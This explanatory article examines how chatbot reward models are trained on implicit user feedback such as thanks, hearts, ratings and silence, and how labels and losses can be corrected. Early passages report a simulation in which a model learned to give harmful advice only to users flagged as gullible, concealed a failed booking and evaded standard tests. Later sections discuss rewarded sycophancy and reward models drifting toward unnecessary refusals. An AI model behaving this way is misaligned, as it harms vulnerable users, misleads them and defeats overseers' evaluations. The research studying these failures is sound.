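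Williams and colleagues wrote the simulated users so that they could approve of harmful answers. In one setting, a series of conversations resembling therapy, they reduced the share of such users to 2 percent to make it more realistic. The model still learned to give those users harmful advice while behaving well with everyone else. When a user described losing his temper with his staff and his wife, the model normally praised him for facing the problem. If its stored notes described the same user as gullible, it told him that his staff and family were to blame.

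These users are more dangerous to train on than people who thank the chatbot for everything, because indiscriminate thanks don't favor one answer over another. Feedback that rewards harmful answers more than good ones pushes the chatbot to give these users harmful answers, as long as it can distinguish them from everyone else. The average across all users would not reveal this, because 98 percent would still be rewarding good answers.

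The notes made the vulnerable users unusually easy to recognise. In further tests, where half the users were vulnerable, the model also learned to identify them by subtler clues, though sometimes less reliably. Commercial chatbots store information about their users, and OpenAI reported that memory had made sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence of a general effect. The simulation cannot measure how many real people would reward such advice.

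Two precautions were only partly successful. Williams and colleagues mixed standard safety examples into the training data, up to 75 percent of it in some runs, but this did little to reduce the harmful behaviour. They also had another language model remove harmful conversations before each round of training. In the booking setting, this stopped the chatbot from claiming that failed bookings had succeeded, but it learned to talk people out of booking instead. It advised a user who was worried about subtitles to try a shorter film before buying a festival pass, without mentioning that the system had failed.

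Standard tests did not detect the problem. On two tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language, the model trained on feedback from users of whom 2 percent were vulnerable scored about the same as before training. Models trained with the extra safety examples even looked safer on these tests, but they still gave harmful advice in the therapy-like conversations. To find the problem, a developer would have to examine the model's answers to the kinds of users and requests that appeared in its training.

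### How users rate conversations that may harm them

Real ratings show a milder version of this pattern. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations with Claude that could disempower the user, meaning that they could leave the user with false beliefs, with value judgements that are not really their own, or acting against their own values. For example, a chatbot might hear only the user's side of a story and confirm that their partner is manipulative.

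Such conversations are uncommon. In a sample of 1.5 million from December 2025, about one in 1,300 had severe potential for false beliefs, the most common severe type. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential of some kind, compared with less than 1 percent of those about software. Relationship support was also one of the uses where Meta's training on hearts had produced the largest gains.

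Sharma and colleagues also analysed more than 500,000 other conversations that users had rated with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential to disempower users got a higher share of thumbs-up than the average rated conversation. This was true for false beliefs, borrowed value judgements and actions, and was consistent across topics.

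When there were signs that users had actually acted against their values or adopted judgements that were not their own, the share of thumbs-up fell below average. Some had sent a message that Claude had drafted and immediately regretted it. The drop is partly due to the method, because the researchers often identified such cases from expressions of regret, and people who regret a conversation are unlikely to give it a thumbs-up. Users who had adopted false beliefs still gave above-average ratings, presumably because they did not know the beliefs were false.

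These results do not prove that people prefer disempowering answers, because each rating covered a whole conversation and nobody knows how the same user would have rated a more careful reply. People who confide in a chatbot may also rate it more generously, whatever it tells them. Anthropic adds in its summary of the study that people who leave ratings may not be typical users, and tend to rate unusually good or bad conversations. But a developer who trains on thumbs uses the same kind of ratings, so any bias in them would affect the reward even if most users did not share it.

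Sharma and colleagues also tested whether a preference model would encourage disempowering answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to invite such answers, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 produce 32 answers to each, and scored them with a preference model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. Selecting the highest-scoring answers did not change the share of disempowering ones much, whereas the thumbs data would have suggested an increase. The prompts were artificial, and the language model that classified the answers sometimes labelled apparently equivalent answers differently, so the test could have missed a small effect in either direction.

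## Cleaning and rebalancing the labels before training

A developer can prevent some of these failures before training by correcting labels, leaving examples out or changing how much each one counts. *WildReward*, a February 2026 paper from a team at Tsinghua University, describes an unusually complete attempt. The team turned users' reactions in WildChat into about 186,000 labelled answers and trained reward models on them, without any comparisons by paid annotators.

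### From reactions to labels

The team kept English and Chinese conversations and removed requests that depended on images, outside documents or tools such as web search. They then had gpt-oss-120b, an open language model, read each user's next message and place the previous answer on one of five levels:

- rejection, when the user criticises the answer or expresses frustration
- correction, when the user points out a mistake or a missing requirement
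- neutral, when the message shows no clear attitude
- positive engagement, when the user builds on the answer with obvious interest or approval
- satisfaction, when the user expresses gratitude or says that the problem is solved

The team prompts the labelling model to rely only on strong evidence and discards answers that are still neutral at the end. Silence and changes of subject therefore don't count as failures. But the top level includes plain gratitude, so an answer followed by "ok thank you!" gets the same label as one followed by "Thanks, this solves it."

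With the neutral answers gone, four levels remain, numbered 1 to 4. The reward model estimates the probability that the level *y* is above each of the first three, and adds these up:

$$R = 1 + P(y > 1) + P(y > 2) + P(y > 3)$$

An answer certain to satisfy scores 4, and one certain to be rejected scores 1. Each answer has its own label, so the developer doesn't need pairs of answers.

Plain praise probably supplies a minority of the positive labels. It was rare in the team's first sample, but the paper's figures imply that the finished data contain roughly 55,000 positive labels and 131,000 negative ones. The other positive labels must come from the engagement level, a recovery step described below, or the rule that lets the labelling model grade the answer itself when a message is unclear. That rule replaces the user's judgement with the model's, and the paper doesn't report how often it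 applied.

The reward models generally performed well. On the hardest part of *RM-Bench* (2024), which tests whether reward models can ignore style and length, the larger one picked the better answer 69.7 percent of the time, compared with 62.8 percent for the best of eight conventional reward models. On another test, RewardBench, it scored lower than most of the conventional models. None of the tests measured whether it favours farewells.

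### Anger at correct refusals

The team read a sample of reactions and noticed users complaining about justified refusals. They then had gpt-oss-120b recheck whether each answer labelled as rejected or corrected was a refusal and, if so, whether the request was harmful. This led them to correct about 572 labels, or one in 325.

To measure the effect, they retrained the smaller reward model (four billion parameters) without this correction, without the recovery step, and without either. The table gives the percentage of *RM-Bench* comparisons in which each version scored the right answer higher.

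| Version | Chat | Maths | Code | Should refuse | Should answer |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Full pipeline | 79.3 | 75.6 | 65.8 | 90.4 | 72.0 |
| Without refusal correction | 80.0 | 74.6 | 64.8 | 28.5 | 97.0 |
| Without recovered praise | 77.3 | 73.6 | 65.5 | 68.3 | 77.5 |
| Without either | 77.0 | 74.5 | 64.8 | 39.7 | 95.5 |

The "should refuse" column covers 284 harmful prompts, such as how to make a bomb. The "should answer" column covers 157 harmless prompts that sound alarming, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game. Correcting the 572 labels raised accuracy on the harmful prompts from 28.5 to 90.4 percent but lowered it on the harmless ones from 97.0 to 72.0 percent.

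So few labels can matter this much because refusals are rare, easy to recognise and almost always unpopular. The paper doesn't give the number of refusals in the data, but suppose that they made up 1 percent of the 186,000 answers, or 1,860, and that users had complained about all of them. A reward model could then give a low score to anything resembling "I can't help with that" and never be wrong in training. Correcting 572 labels would relabel almost a third of those refusals as good answers. The same reasoning applies to any small and distinctive group of answers, such as farewells, so a developer should check the average label for each kind of answer as well as the overall error rate.

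Correcting the 572 labels produced only part of the improvement by itself, raising accuracy on harmful prompts from 39.7 to 68.3 percent without the recovered praise. The recovered praise helped only when the refusals were also corrected, and otherwise made results worse. The paper doesn't explain why, and it gives only one result for each version, so some of the difference may be chance variation between training runs.

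The loss on harmless prompts shows that the correction partly taught the reward model to prefer refusing in general. A reward model that always preferred refusals would score 100 percent on the harmful prompts and 0 on the harmless ones. If the difference in score between refusing and answering follows a bell curve with the same spread for both kinds of prompt, a general shift toward refusing alone that lowered accuracy on harmless prompts to 72 percent would have raised it on harmful ones to about 77 percent. The corrected model reached 90 percent, so it probably also became better at telling the two kinds apart.

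For a chat model, the corrected reward would favour an unnecessary refusal in 28 percent of these harmless cases, while the uncorrected one would favour helping in more than 70 percent of the harmful ones. The prompts are deliberately difficult, so both rates should be lower in ordinary use. The correction looks worthwhile for most products, but a developer who looked only at the harmful prompts would miss the increase in unnecessary refusals. Adding more examples of good answers to alarming but harmless questions might reduce these refusals.

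Relabelling can also discard a fair complaint. *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"* (2026) found in an experiment that people's average satisfaction with occasional refusals rose from 1.23 to 1.91 when the refusals came with explanations. *Let Them Down Easy!* (2025) found that direct refusals drew the most negative reactions and partial help the least negative. A user who is angry at a correct refusal may therefore be right that it was curt. A developer can keep that information by using the complaint only to compare refusals with each other, not with harmful answers.

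### How a thank-you can spread

The recovery step looks for good answers that users didn't comment on. If an answer drew a positive reaction, the pipeline examines neutral answers within two turns of it. It changes a neutral label to positive when the numerical representations of the requests behind the two answers have a similarity above 0.6. This added 12,310 examples to the positive group, a 29 percent increase.

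The reasoning is that a user who is pleased with one answer was probably content with nearby answers on the same topic. But a label based on a reflexive thank-you could spread in the same way. Suppose the user with the March formula says nothing about it and asks for the same formula for April. The chatbot makes the same mistake, leaving out 30 April, and the user types "ok thank you!" The April formula gets the top label. Because the two requests are nearly identical, the March formula becomes a positive example too, even though both formulas are wrong. This is an inference from the rule, and *WildReward* doesn't report how often it happens.

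To support the step, the team examined 20 examples, and 18 (90 percent) fitted their expectation. With a sample that small, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 70 to 97 percent. Between about 350 and 3,700 of the 12,310 labels could therefore be wrong, with about 1,200 as the best guess. An error count of 1,200 would be twice the number of refusals whose correction changed the reward model so much, although these errors may be spread over many kinds of answer and so do less harm.

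Removing the recovered examples from the full pipeline lowered accuracy by two percentage points on chat and on maths, which gives the step some support. Without the refusal correction, however, the recovered examples made almost no difference to maths. A safer version would spread a label only from messages with evaluative content, such as "this solves it", and not from thanks alone. Checking 300 recovered examples instead of 20 would narrow the uncertainty to about three points either way.

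### Dropping closing turns

A developer who wants fewer farewells might remove closing turns. This could mean removing the chatbot's replies to people who are leaving, such as "You're welcome! Have a great day!", or not counting the user's closing message as a judgement of the answer before it.

Removing the replies loses little, because they contain almost nothing a chat model needs to learn. *WildReward* does much of this incidentally, since it excludes requests of fewer than five words and answers of fewer than ten. The same filter would have removed many of the goodbyes that received heart reactions in Meta's data. But a reward model trained without farewells may score them unpredictably when the chat model produces them. Keeping some farewells from the middle of conversations, labelled as bad answers, would help train the reward model to score them low.

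Ignoring closing messages loses much more useful feedback. Because thanks usually come last, it would remove most of the typed praise in a log, including reports such as "thanks, that fixed it". A rule that drops only bare thanks keeps those reports.

The developer must also identify closing turns from the user's message before the answer. Removing the last answer in every conversation would discard both the useless replies that drove users away and the complete answers that left them with nothing more to ask.

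### Comparing like with like

A developer can keep closing turns but compare them only with each other. In the invented log where a tenth of turns are closing turns, they make up 36 percent of thanked answers but only 9 percent of unthanked ones. If the developer pairs thanked and unthanked answers at random, closing turns will be four times as common among the preferred answers as among the rejected ones. Pairing closing turns with closing turns, and earlier turns with earlier turns, makes closing turns equally common in both groups. The pairs still contain information about quality, because when one answer is good and the other bad, the thanked one is the good one about two-thirds of the time, in both closing and earlier turns.

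The same approach works for tasks, and research on refusals shows how much it can matter. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, studied whether users of 15 chat models sent another message after a refusal. With one model, Koala-13b, users whose prompts had some risky content were 21 percentage points less likely to continue if the model refused. After Kireyev adjusted for what the prompts asked and how risky they were, the gap fell to 3 points and was no longer distinguishable from zero. People who sent prompts that tended to be refused were less likely to continue anyway, so a developer using continuation as feedback would have blamed the refusals for a difference that came mostly from the prompts.

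Adjustment does not remove every effect, and a drop of 17 points remained for the March 2023 version of GPT-4. Kireyev's method relies on the randomness in how chat models choose their words, so that the same model sometimes refuses a prompt and sometimes answers it. He suggests using the method for other features that vary in this way, such as length and hedging. It might also work for farewells, though nobody has yet published such a test.

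Matching discards conversations that have no close counterpart. For the model Vicuna-13b, Kireyev had 537 refused conversations in the risky group but could form only 61 close pairs. Looser matching produces more pairs but can make them meaningless. When he matched prompts only on their risk scores, a request for "python code to destroy world" was paired with an exam question about a facial nerve. Matching on "coding" or "personal advice" would have the same weakness if those groups contained very different requests. For thanks, a developer could first match on position and broad task, then check whether the paired requests are comparable.

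### Limiting each user's share

Even after matching, a few people can supply most of the labels. In the earlier example of a million messages, 1,000 habitual thankers gave 80 percent of the thanks. If the developer keeps at most one thanked answer per user, about 2,960 of the 10,000 thanked answers remain, and the habitual thankers' share falls to 34 percent. With a limit of two, about 4,000 remain and their share is 50 percent.

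Recommender systems have used this kind of limit for years. *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations* (Covington and Adams, 2016) describes generating a fixed number of training examples per user so that a small group of very active viewers would not dominate. A developer who wants to keep all the data can instead weight the examples so that every user counts equally in total. *Personalized Turn-Level User Conversation Satisfaction Benchmark* (Wang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) applies the same principle when comparing chat models, averaging satisfaction within each user before averaging across users.

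Heavy users can distort estimates of what keeps people talking, as well as the totals. In Kireyev's largest group of conversations, 92.9 percent came from internet addresses that appeared more than once. In another group, refusals by GPT-3.5 seemed to make people 8.2 percentage points more likely to continue, though the estimate was very uncertain. Much of this apparent effect came from users who kept retrying a refused request. When Kireyev compared only conversations from different addresses, the figure fell to 1.9 points. A developer who had treated continuing as approval would have rewarded the model for refusals that led to these retries.

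*WildReward* provides the most direct evidence for spreading examples across more people. It compared pairs of training sets of the same size, one with ten times as many users as the other. At every size tested, the reward model trained on data from more users was more accurate on *RM-Bench*. A developer should therefore choose 10 labels each from 10,000 people over 100 labels each from 1,000.

This doesn't show that giving habitual thankers a smaller share of the feedback caused the improvement. More users also bring more topics and fewer repeated requests, either of which could make a reward model more accurate. A developer could separate these explanations by varying the number of users while keeping the mix of tasks the same.

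One disadvantage of limits is that they reduce the influence of the people who use the product most, whose needs may deserve more weight. Limits also require user identifiers. LMSYS-Chat-1M has none, and WildChat's hashed IP addresses can combine several people in one office or split one person across two networks. Even with a limit, a thank-you from someone who thanks the chatbot for everything counts as much as one from someone who has never thanked it before.

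### Subtracting a user's usual rate

That last problem calls for measuring each reaction against the user's own habits, an idea older than chatbots. Some people give every film four stars, and Bell and Koren's *Improved Neighborhood-based Collaborative Filtering* removed such broad effects from ratings before comparing them. Researchers who study human judges similarly estimate how severe each judge is. *VetScore* (2026) does this with a statistical model that separates annotators' severity from the potential harm of the veterinary claims they assessed.

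The simplest correction for thanks records 1 for a thanked answer and 0 for an unthanked one, then subtracts the share of answers that user normally gives thanks for. The reward model learns to predict the result. If Anna thanks the chatbot every time and Ben almost never does, an answer Anna thanks it for scores 0, while one Ben thanks it for scores close to 1.

| | Anna | Ben |
|---|---:|---:|
| Answers received | 50 | 50 |
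| Answers thanked | 50 | 1 |
| Usual rate | 100% | 2% |
| Adjusted label for a thanked answer | 0 | +0.98 |
| Adjusted label for an unthanked answer | – | −0.02 |

Before the adjustment, Anna supplied 50 of the 51 positive labels. Afterwards, her thanks don't favour any answer over another, and Ben's single thank-you stands out. *Once Generated, Ranked* (2026) describes the same behaviour in a recommender system, where a reward that never varies for a user becomes zero and provides no training signal. If Anna later left one answer in 50 unthanked, that answer would get a label of −0.98, the strongest signal in her record, even if she had only been interrupted.

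New users need different treatment. Someone who has received one answer and given thanks for it has a rate of 100 percent, like Anna, but probably isn't a habitual thanker. The usual remedy is to blend the user's own rate with the overall rate. If a user has given thanks *k* times for *n* answers, and the overall rate is 1 percent, the developer can add five imaginary answers at that rate:

$$\text{blended rate} = \frac{k + 5 \times 0.01}{n + 5}$$

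The new user's blended rate is 17.5 percent, so their thank-you still counts for about 0.8. Anna's rate is 91 percent, so each of her thank-yous counts for only 0.09. Ben's rate hardly changes. The number five is a choice, and a developer should set it by testing which value best predicts users' later behaviour.

In *PEBS*, Raj (2026) tested a more elaborate form of this method on 1,394 people who had rated chatbot answers from 0 to 100. For each person, he estimated an offset, which is how high they rate in general, and a slope, which is how strongly their ratings respond to the reward model's score. He then blended both with the average. This reduced the error in predicting people's ratings by 8.58 percent compared with treating everyone alike. Correcting the offset alone reduced it by 7.46 percent. When he fitted the corrections on earlier ratings and tested them on later ones, the reduction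 was still 7.55 percent, so people's rating habits were fairly stable.

These gains are weaker evidence about quality than they appear. Raj found that the offset correction worked even when he scrambled the reward model's scores, because knowing that someone rates generously helps predict their ratings regardless of the answer. As long as the slope is positive, the method also never changes which of two answers ranks higher for the same person. It increased the error for 28.1 percent of people. It needed at least five ratings per person, and with about three it was worse than no correction.

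Wang, Guo and colleagues provide separate evidence that such habits carry over from one task to another. They had a language model predict how users would rate answers about topics such as recipes and travel, then shifted its predictions to match each user's average rating on other tasks. On a subset of 20 users, agreement with the real ratings rose from 0.281 to 0.339, where 1 is perfect agreement. They added the user's habit because they wanted to predict satisfaction, but a developer who wants to learn about quality would subtract it.

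Thanks are harder to adjust than ratings because they are rare. If a user gives no thanks for 20 answers, their true rate could still be as high as 14 percent. The adjustment can therefore identify people like Anna but can't reliably tell most other users apart. Raj's method also predicted a gain of 18 percent on a dataset of ordered preference categories but achieved less than 1 percent, so it may need changes before it is applied to yes-or-no signals. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) found that inconsistency in annotators' judgements varied with the topic and was not a stable personal trait. Politeness may vary with the topic too, so someone might thank the chatbot for recipes but not for code.

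The most serious objection is that subtraction can remove real differences in quality. Let *g* and *b* again be the signal rates for good and bad answers, this time for one user, let *q* be the chance that an answer is good, and let *q̄* be the average of *q* over all the answers the user receives. Subtracting the user's usual rate of thanks leaves:

$$[\,b + (g - b)\,q\,] - [\,b + (g - b)\,\bar{q}\,] = (g - b)(q - \bar{q})$$

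Adjusting for each user removes *b*, the user's tendency to thank the chatbot for bad answers, as intended. But the label now measures only whether an answer was better than that user's average. If Anna always thanks the chatbot because it answers all her questions correctly, its answers to her get a label of zero, while an equally good answer to someone it usually fails would get a positive label. A developer who adjusts for users should therefore have experts check some answers given to users who thank the chatbot often and some given to users who rarely do, to find out whether the first group is more polite or gets better answers.

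The gap between *g* and *b* also remains, and it can differ between users. Ben's one thank-you gets a label of +0.98 whether the answer impressed him or he was just leaving in a good mood. Combining the adjustment with matching by position would help with people who give thanks only when they leave, but estimating the gap requires answers of known quality. *CleanRM* (Pan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses a few audited labels for this purpose and corrects the training objective instead of the labels.

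## Correcting the training objective for silence and reflexive praise

A developer can also keep the labels and change the loss, the formula that sets how heavily training penalises each wrong prediction. The usual loss penalises a reward model for giving a high score to an answer that drew no thanks, even though users accept most good answers in silence. A corrected loss accounts for the chance that silence or a thank-you is misleading.

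### Silence as an unknown

*Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2026, introduces a loss of this kind called ImplicitRM. The method treats each reaction as the product of two yes-or-no variables, whether the user liked the answer and whether they were inclined to act:

$$\text{feedback} = \text{preference} \times \text{action}$$

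Positive feedback appears in the log only when both variables are 1. The two variables divide users into four groups, three of which look the same because they are silent.

| Group | Liked the answer | Inclined to act | Feedback | Probability after silence |
|---|---|---|---|---:|
| Positive and active | Yes | Yes | Positive | 0% |
| Negative and active | No | Yes | None | 4.3% |
| Positive and passive | Yes | No | None | 57.4% |
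| Negative and passive | No | No | None | 38.3% |

The last column is a worked example. One small neural network estimates *q*, the probability that the user liked the answer, and another estimates *a*, the propensity. Suppose they give 0.6 and 0.1 for an answer, and the user says nothing. The probability that the user liked it anyway is:

$$P(\text{liked} \mid \text{silence}) = \frac{q(1-a)}{1-qa} = \frac{0.6 \times 0.9}{0.94} \approx 0.574$$

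ImplicitRM therefore counts the answer as about 57 percent positive, not as a failure. The silence lowers the estimate only slightly, from 60 percent, because this user would probably have been silent anyway.

These probabilities become the training targets. If *w* is the probability that the user liked the answer, given what the log shows, the loss for the preference network is:

$$-\,w \log q - (1-w)\log(1-q)$$

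The target *w* is 1 after positive feedback and 0.574 after this silence. The propensity network has the same kind of loss, with *a* in place of *q*. Its target is also 1 after positive feedback, but 0.043 after silence, because only one of the three silent groups was inclined to act.

Training alternates between two steps. The first computes the group probabilities from the current estimates of *q* and *a*. The second holds those probabilities fixed and moves each network towards its targets. Both steps then repeat with the new estimates. If answers like this one draw feedback 6 percent of the time, the average target is 0.06 × 1 + 0.94 × 0.574 = 0.60, which equals the current estimate, so the estimate doesn't change. If they draw feedback more often, the estimate rises.

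### Confusing preference with propensity

The log would show the same 6 percent rate with *q* = 0.6 and *a* = 0.1 as with *q* = 0.1 and *a* = 0.6. In the second case, nearly everyone dislikes the answer, the few who like it usually react, and a silent user has only a 4 percent chance of having liked it.

The paper proves that ImplicitRM's loss is unbiased if the group probabilities are correct, but those probabilities depend on the quantities the method is meant to estimate. As the paper describes them, the two networks receive the same input, have the same structure and use mirror-image losses, so nothing in the formulas determines which one learns preference.

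A developer could reduce this ambiguity by giving the propensity network only the conversation before the answer. That network could still learn that people react more at closing turns or in personal conversations, but only the preference network could account for differences between two answers to the same prompt. The overall level of *q* would still be uncertain, but ranking answers to the same prompt doesn't require knowing it.

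### Results on simulated feedback

The researchers tested ImplicitRM on three public datasets of answers scored by people or language models. They split the scores at the median to define liked and disliked answers, hid much of the positive feedback, and trained reward models on what remained. They compared ImplicitRM with 14 other correction methods and a baseline that treats silence as dislike. The table gives R², the share of variation in the true labels that the reward model's scores explain. A perfect model would get 1, and one that always predicts the average would get 0.

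| Dataset | Silence as dislike | Best other method | ImplicitRM |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| HelpSteer | 0.12 | 0.28 | 0.31 |
| UltraFeedback | 0.15 | 0.48 | 0.52 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.79 |

Most of the improvement comes from no longer treating silence as dislike, which several older methods also avoid. ImplicitRM's lead over the best of them is small, and on the first two datasets one of them had a lower average error. On UltraFeedback, ImplicitRM's advantage over the baseline grew from about 0.10 to 0.65 as the share of liked answers that received feedback fell from 90 to 10 percent. The experiments did not go below 10 percent, and thanks and hearts are usually much rarer than that.

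The simulation is also a weak test of selection bias. As the paper describes it, a simulated user's chance of reacting depended only on whether the answer was good, so users were no more likely to react to some topics than to others, or at the end of a conversation. The researchers then hid or restored positive feedback at random.

To test whether silent satisfaction mattered, the researchers removed the "positive and passive" group from ImplicitRM's calculation. All silence then counts as dislike, which makes the loss identical to the baseline's, so the two should score about the same. But on PKU-SafeRLHF the baseline scored 0.55 and the reduced version scored either 0.65 or 0.68, because the paper's table and text label the versions differently. Part of ImplicitRM's advantage may therefore come from different training settings or from chance.

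The researchers also used the reward models to train chat models. With ImplicitRM, a Qwen2.5 model with seven billion parameters gave safe answers to 92.6 percent of harmful requests in HarmBench, compared with 83.8 percent for the baseline and 90.6 percent for the next-best method. The test counts even curt refusals as safe and includes no harmless requests, so it would not show whether a model refuses too much.

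### When users thank a bad answer

ImplicitRM assigns every answer with positive feedback to the "positive and active" group with a probability of 100 percent. Reflexive thanks routinely break this assumption. A misclick would also break it, a problem the paper acknowledges and leaves to future work.

In the earlier example of closing turns, 60 percent of answers are good, and users give thanks for 10 percent of good answers (*g*) and 5 percent of bad ones (*b*). The probability that a thanked answer is good is therefore 0.75, not 1. For an unthanked answer it is 0.59, so close to the original 60 percent that silence provides almost no evidence.

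Suppose ImplicitRM has somehow learned the correct propensity for good answers, 10 percent. If an answer draws thanks 8 percent of the time, the model divides 8 by 10 and estimates an 80 percent chance that the answer is good. An answer that is certainly bad still draws thanks 5 percent of the time, so its estimate is 50 percent. The better answer still ranks higher, but its lead is 30 percentage points, half of what it should be.

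Dividing by the propensity does stop closing turns from looking better than earlier ones. Both rates of thanks are a fifth as high in mid-conversation as at closing turns, so if ImplicitRM were given the correct propensity at each point, it would estimate that 80 percent of answers were good in both places. The estimates match only because *b* is half of *g* in both places. If courtesy raised *b* at closing turns to 8 percent and left *g* at 10 percent, the estimate there would be 92 percent.

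To remove reflexive thanks as well, the developer has to solve the signal-rate formula for *q*, with *t* as the observed rate of thanks:

$$q = \frac{t-b}{g-b}$$

Here that gives (0.08 − 0.05) / (0.10 − 0.05), or 0.6, which is correct. Any error in *t* grows when divided by the gap between *g* and *b*. With a gap of five percentage points, measuring *t* half a point too high raises the estimate of *q* by 10 points. With a gap of one point, the same error raises the estimate by 50 points, which can produce impossible estimates such as 110 percent.

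Applied to single answers, the same formula gives an answer a label of (1 − 0.05) / 0.05 = 19 if the user says thank you and −1 if not. These labels don't make sense as descriptions of any one answer, but if 8 percent of answers have a label of 19 and 92 percent have −1, the average is exactly 0.6. Because the labels have so much random variation, a developer would need about 45,000 of them to estimate the share of good answers to within five points, compared with about 370 answers checked by experts.

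### Where the corrected loss comes from

The same idea works for the loss itself. In 2013, Natarajan, Dhillon and colleagues, in *Learning with Noisy Labels*, showed how to change a loss so that its average over noisy labels equals the ordinary loss over correct ones. Let *L*₁ be the penalty if the answer is really good and *L*₀ the penalty if it is really bad. In terms of thanks, the corrected losses are:

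$$\text{thanked: } \frac{(1-b)L_1-(1-g)L_0}{g-b} \qquad \text{not thanked: } \frac{gL_0-bL_1}{g-b}$$

At the rates above, a thanked answer has a loss of 19*L*₁ − 18*L*₀ and an unthanked one has a loss of 2*L*₀ − *L*₁. Users thank the AI for 10 percent of good answers, so the average loss for good answers is 0.1 × (19*L*₁ − 18*L*₀) + 0.9 × (2*L*₀ − *L*₁), which equals *L*₁. The same calculation for bad answers gives *L*₀, so on average the reward model learns as if every label were correct.

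Natarajan and colleagues also prove a limit on how much worse the trained model can be than the best available one. Part of that limit is proportional to 1/(*g* − *b*), so the guarantee weakens as the two rates get closer. They report accuracy above 88 percent on an artificial dataset with 40 percent of the labels corrupted. Learning from thanks is harder, because in this example 90 percent of good answers have the wrong label.

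The negative terms also let a large model keep lowering its loss without learning anything useful, by memorising which answers drew thanks. As a reward model becomes certain that a thanked answer is good, *L*₀ grows without limit, so 19*L*₁ − 18*L*₀ falls without limit. An upper limit on the loss would prevent this, and the 2013 proof covers only losses that have one, but the usual loss for reward models does not. A developer should therefore stop training early, using expert-checked answers rather than the corrected loss to decide when.

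If the developer only needs to sort answers into good and bad, Natarajan and colleagues offer a simpler method. An answer is more likely good than bad if its predicted rate of thanks is above the midpoint between *b* and *g*, here 7.5 percent. The developer has to estimate only the midpoint, rather than both *b* and *g*, and doesn't have to divide. The method doesn't give *q*, but it would be enough for choosing which answers a chat model should imitate.

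The correction also extends to preference models. If a share *ε* of pairs name the wrong answer as better, *L* is the usual loss for a pair and *L′* is the loss with the answers swapped, the formula becomes:

$$\frac{(1-\varepsilon)L-\varepsilon L'}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

When a developer pairs a thanked answer with a comparable unthanked one, and exactly one of them is good, the thanked answer is the worse one about a third of the time. The corrected loss is then 2*L* − *L′*, with far smaller weights than 19 and −18. Direct preference optimisation trains the chat model on pairs without a separate reward model. Its loss has the same form, and the same correction makes it more robust to wrong labels. However, a single error rate doesn't fit pairs where both answers are good or both are bad, because neither answer is the right choice.

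### Why the log alone cannot supply *g* and *b*

Every version of the correction needs the error rates, which *Peer Loss Functions* (2019) describes as the bottleneck in using these methods. An 8 percent rate of thanks fits the example above, but it also fits 80 percent of answers being good, with *g* at 10 percent and *b* at zero, or 30 percent being good, with *g* at 15 percent and *b* at 5. If *g* and *b* are both 8 percent, any share of good answers fits. Collecting more of the same data makes the 8 percent more precise but doesn't help to choose between these explanations.

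If a developer assumes that nobody thanks a chatbot for a bad answer, learning from positive and unlabelled examples is a special case of the noisy-label problem, as *Unbiased Loss Functions for Multilabel Classification with Missing Labels* (2021) explains, but the developer still needs to know or estimate the share of truly positive cases. That is why ImplicitRM could confuse preference with propensity.

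*Debiased Recommendation with Noisy Feedback* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) estimates the error rates by making a stronger assumption, that at least one item in a recommender system is certain to please and at least one is certain not to. If the error rates are the same everywhere, the highest predicted rate of positive feedback is *g*, the probability that a pleased user gives positive feedback, and the lowest is *b*, the probability that a user who isn't pleased gives it anyway. Nobody has to know in advance which items these are.

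The first part of the assumption seems reasonable for chatbots, since some answers are surely right and others surely wrong. The problem is the assumption that error rates are constant. In the earlier example, the lowest rate of thanks was 1 percent, for bad answers in mid-conversation, and the highest was 10 percent, for good answers at closing turns. A developer who used these rates as *b* and *g* would calculate that a good mid-conversation answer, thanked 2 percent of the time, had an 11 percent chance of being good. A bad closing answer, thanked 5 percent of the time, would get 44 percent, a higher score only because the user was leaving.

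### Using an audited sample

The alternative is to have experts judge some answers, as in the audit described earlier. Whoever checks the sample also decides what "good" means. If they run the code, *q* is the probability that an answer is correct, but if they ask users the next day, it is the probability that those users were satisfied.

Correcting the loss takes a larger audit than finding out whether thanks contain any information. Checking 150 thanked and 150 unthanked answers would usually be enough to show that thanks contain some. But if 75 percent of the thanked answers in that sample were good, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 68 to 82 percent. With the rates above, the gap between *g* and *b* could then be between three and seven points, and the weights in the corrected loss would vary with it. Checking 1,500 of each would narrow that range to about 4.3 to 5.7 points.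 The developer would need a sample that size for each kind of situation in which the rates differ.

CleanRM tries to avoid separate audits by learning how the error rates vary. Pan and colleagues train a network to predict two error rates for each answer, then use them to calculate a corrected label with the same formula that gave 19 and −1. They compare the corrected labels with the audited ones using optimal transport, a method for matching two collections of items with the least total mismatch. The mismatch is small when the two labels agree and the two texts are similar. The network adjusts its error rates to minimize the total mismatch, and the reward model then trains with the corrected loss.

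On HelpSteer, with audited labels for 5 percent of the training data, CleanRM had an R² of 0.34. Training on the noisy labels gave −0.19, which is worse than always predicting the average, and the best of 20 other methods reached 0.29. A version of CleanRM with a single error rate reached 0.10. That version also assumed that good answers lose their positive label as often as bad ones gain one, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of varying the rates. The assumption would be badly wrong if thanks were the label, because users stay silent after a good answer far more often than they give thanks after a bad one.

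These labels also had simulated errors. In their sensitivity test, Pan and colleagues varied the average error rates only up to 20 percent, which leaves a gap of at least 60 points between *g* and *b*. The gap for thanks may be five points or one, and nobody knows whether the method still works with a gap that small. Auditing 5 percent of a log of a million answers would also require 50,000 expert judgements.

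### Correcting for who responds as well

When some kinds of answers attract more ratings than others, the loss needs a further correction for selection bias. The standard correction divides each rating's loss by its propensity, the probability that the answer would be rated. If users rate 1 percent of coding answers and 4 percent of personal ones, a rating on a coding answer counts for 100 answers and one on a personal answer counts for 25. This restores each kind of answer to its share of the full log, as long as the propensities are correct.

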